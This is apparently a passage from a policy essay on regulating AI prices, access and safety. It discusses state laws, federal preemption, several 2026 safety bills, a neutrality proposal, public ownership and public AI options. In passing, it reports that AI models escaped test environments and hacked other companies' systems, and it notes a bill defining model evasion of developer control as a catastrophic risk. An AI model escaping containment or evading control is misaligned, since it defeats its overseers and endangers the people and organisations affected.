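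### Could a state act first?

New York already limits the price of an information service. Its Affordable Broadband Act, which took effect in January 2025, requires larger internet providers to offer low-income households a basic plan for no more than $15 a month. A federal appeals court upheld the law in 2024. The court reasoned that Congress had not reserved this kind of price control for the federal government, and that the FCC could not stop states from regulating rates it had no power to regulate itself.

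The same reasoning would help a state that wanted to cap AI prices. But AT&T responded to the New York law by withdrawing its wireless home internet service from the state, and an AI developer might also withdraw from a state that capped its prices, especially a small one.

States also can't control prices in other states. In 1935, a year after *Nebbia*, the Supreme Court stopped New York from extending its minimum milk prices to milk that a dealer had bought in Vermont. California could try to cap what customers in California pay for tokens, but it could not control what a developer charges in Texas.

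President Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws. His December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and told officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers too burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law. According to a June 2026 news report that Ramzanali cites, officials had not yet said whether they would withhold the money.

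Congress could override state AI laws, but it has not done so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. The next year, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a narrower version, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the draft targeted state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It probably would not have covered a limit on the price of access, since such a limit concerns the sale of a finished model. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also have overridden state AI laws.

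Technology companies still want one national set of rules. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that they have lost fights over it in the Senate and in Connecticut. The leading bills at the end of 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place.

### Bills about dangerous models

Altman's comparison with electricity and water has influenced commentary, such as Sitaraman's October essay, but does not seem to have inspired any of the main proposals in Congress. The safety bills followed incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments. The Vanderbilt neutrality text came out in January 2026, before Altman spoke, and proposals for publicly run AI are even older. The politicians who want public ownership have given other reasons for it.

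Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three safety bills with a similar design. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The main differences are in how far the government could go:

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
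- The FRONTIER Act, in Trahan's revised version, has no binding federal safety standards.
- The draft SAFE AI Act, from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast models gain new abilities. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Hashim and colleagues mention no rule on prices, service to all customers or neutrality in any of these bills. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers, but no such rule. In it, Jacobs complained that AI companies "write their own rules" while their models hack other companies' systems.

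The July version of the FRONTIER Act addresses catastrophic risks from AI. It would not limit a developer's prices or require it to supply competitors, as utility regulation could. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident where the model plays a specified role, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing these risks and pay for an independent audit each year. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and emergency orders to deal with imminent danger.

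The bill could nevertheless help someone drafting a neutrality law. It limits "foundation model" to models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, so it would leave out the spam filter that the Vanderbilt text might cover by accident. It also sets a size threshold, which the Vanderbilt text lacks. A "large frontier developer" must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Borrowing that threshold would exempt small startups, but Obernolte and Trahan chose it to identify companies whose models might be dangerous. It would leave out a cloud company that only resold other developers' models, even if thousands of businesses depended on the service.

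Advocacy groups have also concentrated on safety. In a September 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards, mandatory independent testing and freedom for states to go further, but not for rules on price or access. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much more drastic bill. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that it would permanently ban AI far more capable than people and create a Cabinet department to police the industry.

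### The neutrality proposal in the Senate

Ramzanali presented the Vanderbilt proposal to the Senate's telecommunications subcommittee on July 30, 2026. He said the rule should apply to every provider that competes with the startups it supplies, regardless of which company is ahead.

One of his precedents was the company that Samuel Morse set up in 1846 to sell telegraph service. Under its rules, the company served customers in order of arrival, "without regard to sex, wealth, or station," but let government messages go first in a great public emergency. In 1860 Congress made first-come, first-served treatment a condition of its subsidy for a transcontinental telegraph line. Congress could similarly require equal treatment only from AI developers that accept federal money. That would be easier to defend in court than a rule for every developer, though a company could avoid the duty by refusing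 the money.

Much of the testimony was about other subjects. Ramzanali wanted the government to test models before release without banning open-weight ones, and he urged the committee to investigate AI financing before a crash. He also proposed a fee on data centers, modeled on cable television franchise fees. Since 1984, federal law has let local governments charge cable companies up to 5 percent of their cable revenue. Ramzanali would replace state subsidies for data centers with a minimum fee paid to local governments, which could bargain for more or refuse the data center. He thinks states require very little in return for the current subsidies. In Missouri, for example, a data center can avoid state and local sales taxes by creating 10 jobs and investing $25 million. His fee would compensate the neighbors of data centers but would not make AI cheaper.

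Senators have since shown more interest in testing than in neutrality. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) covers the principles that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the full committee, released in October. The principles overlap with Ramzanali's advice on testing, but his influence is impossible to judge because so many other people also wanted testing. No senator appears to have introduced a bill based on his neutrality rule.

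### Public ownership

In June 2026 Sanders proposed that the government take 50 percent stakes in the big AI companies and hold them in a sovereign wealth fund. According to Mike Dolan's Reuters column, republished in The Sun Daily, Sanders argued that the public should share in the profits and help decide the technology's future because developers had built AI from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations.

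Trump expressed interest within days, saying government shareholding "almost becomes a partnership with the American public." US officials had already held preliminary talks with AI companies, including with Altman. Under the plan they discussed, the companies would give up shares voluntarily, and American households might receive dividends.

Dolan's question about "quasi-utilities" came out of this debate. He suggested that if governments considered AI vital to economic and military security, they might eventually treat AI companies as state-run utilities. He also cited the historian Nicholas Mulder, who describes a worldwide wave of nationalization in which governments have taken half a trillion dollars of assets since 2020. He did not mention Altman's remark about meters.

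Owning shares does not by itself control prices or guarantee anyone access. The government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and Dolan reports that it had grown in value from $10 billion to $50 billion by the following June. But the deal gave the government no seat on Intel's board and no say over what Intel charges for chips, and the government agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

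A 50 percent stake would give the government more influence, but also a financial reason to keep prices high. Suppose the government owned half of a developer that made $10 billion a year in profit. A price cut that reduced the profit to $6 billion would save customers money but cost the public fund $2 billion. The fund's managers might well oppose the cut, particularly if the government had promised households a dividend. The private shareholders would also lose $2 billion, and might sue if they thought the government was using its votes at their expense.

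A government can also get control over a company without owning much of it. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a "golden share" that lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters but carries no right to profits. Lawmakers who wanted a say over AI prices would need a similar power that specifically covers prices, or an ordinary price law.

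Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, used his Senate campaign to argue for public ownership of AI and for regulating AI companies as public utilities (Gibbons, 2026, *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI*). He said that no other industry had the same potential to change the social contract or "cause human demise." This is an unusual argument for utility status, because that status does little to prevent a catastrophe.

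El-Sayed, who supports utility regulation, won his Senate seat in November and will soon take office, though his colleagues may have other priorities. In *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders list fair and universal access to AI among the issues that had not yet reached the public agenda.

### Publicly run AI

A government could instead offer its own AI service and let customers choose between it and private ones. It would not have to set private companies' prices, because they could not charge much more than the public service for work that both did equally well.

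Governments have tried several kinds of public AI. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, describe four approaches:

- A government gets access from private companies. In an American pilot program for researchers, for example, Amazon's cloud business provides computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic have donated access to models and development tools.
- It pays for networks of universities and research institutes, as New York does with its Empire AI computing center in Buffalo.
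- It works through companies that it owns or strongly influences, as China does.
- It builds and runs its own AI service alongside private ones, which Sitaraman and Parek call a public option.

The first approach is the fastest, but it does not create a new competitor. Sitaraman and Parek warn that it can strengthen the dominant companies and leave the government dependent on them. A public option avoids these risks, but the government has to be able to build and run it.

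Glenn Lockwood, who has worked in government supercomputing and the AI industry, doubts that the government could hire the staff it would need to run AI. His *A critique of the call for public AI* responds to a 2024 Vanderbilt paper that proposed both publicly run AI and utility-style regulation. The paper suggested that the government could hire "more affordable mission-driven staff." Lockwood calls this absurd because people with the necessary skills can earn far more at private companies, and he thinks pay is only part of the difficulty. Sitaraman and Parek partly concede the point, saying that research networks would need massive scale to compete with private companies for talent.

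Lockwood also argues that the government already gets good results from partnerships. Contractors run national laboratories such as Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and technology companies build their supercomputers. Much of the software behind AI is open to anyone, including the government. This is a good argument against building everything from chips to chatbots in-house, but a public option could use contractors too. It would mainly need to control its prices and who could use it.

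Lockwood's objections to utility-style rules are less convincing. He asks whether antitrust law already prevents discrimination between customers, but under *Trinko* it usually does not. He also points out that electricity and water companies have to be near their customers, whereas AI development could move to countries with fewer rules. Some of it could, but a law can apply to every company that sells to American customers, so a developer would have to give up those sales to escape it. Europe's Digital Markets Act already applies to American companies in this way.

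A public service would not have to match the best private models. In September 2025, Swiss public universities and their national supercomputing center released Apertus, an open model they had trained themselves, though it was less capable than the leading commercial models. A government could also run open-weight models made by others, which would require engineers to operate data centers but few top researchers. Such a service might be good enough for a school tutoring program, and it would give some startups an alternative if a supplier cut them off. It would help much less with work that only the newest models can do, where private developers have the most power over their customers.
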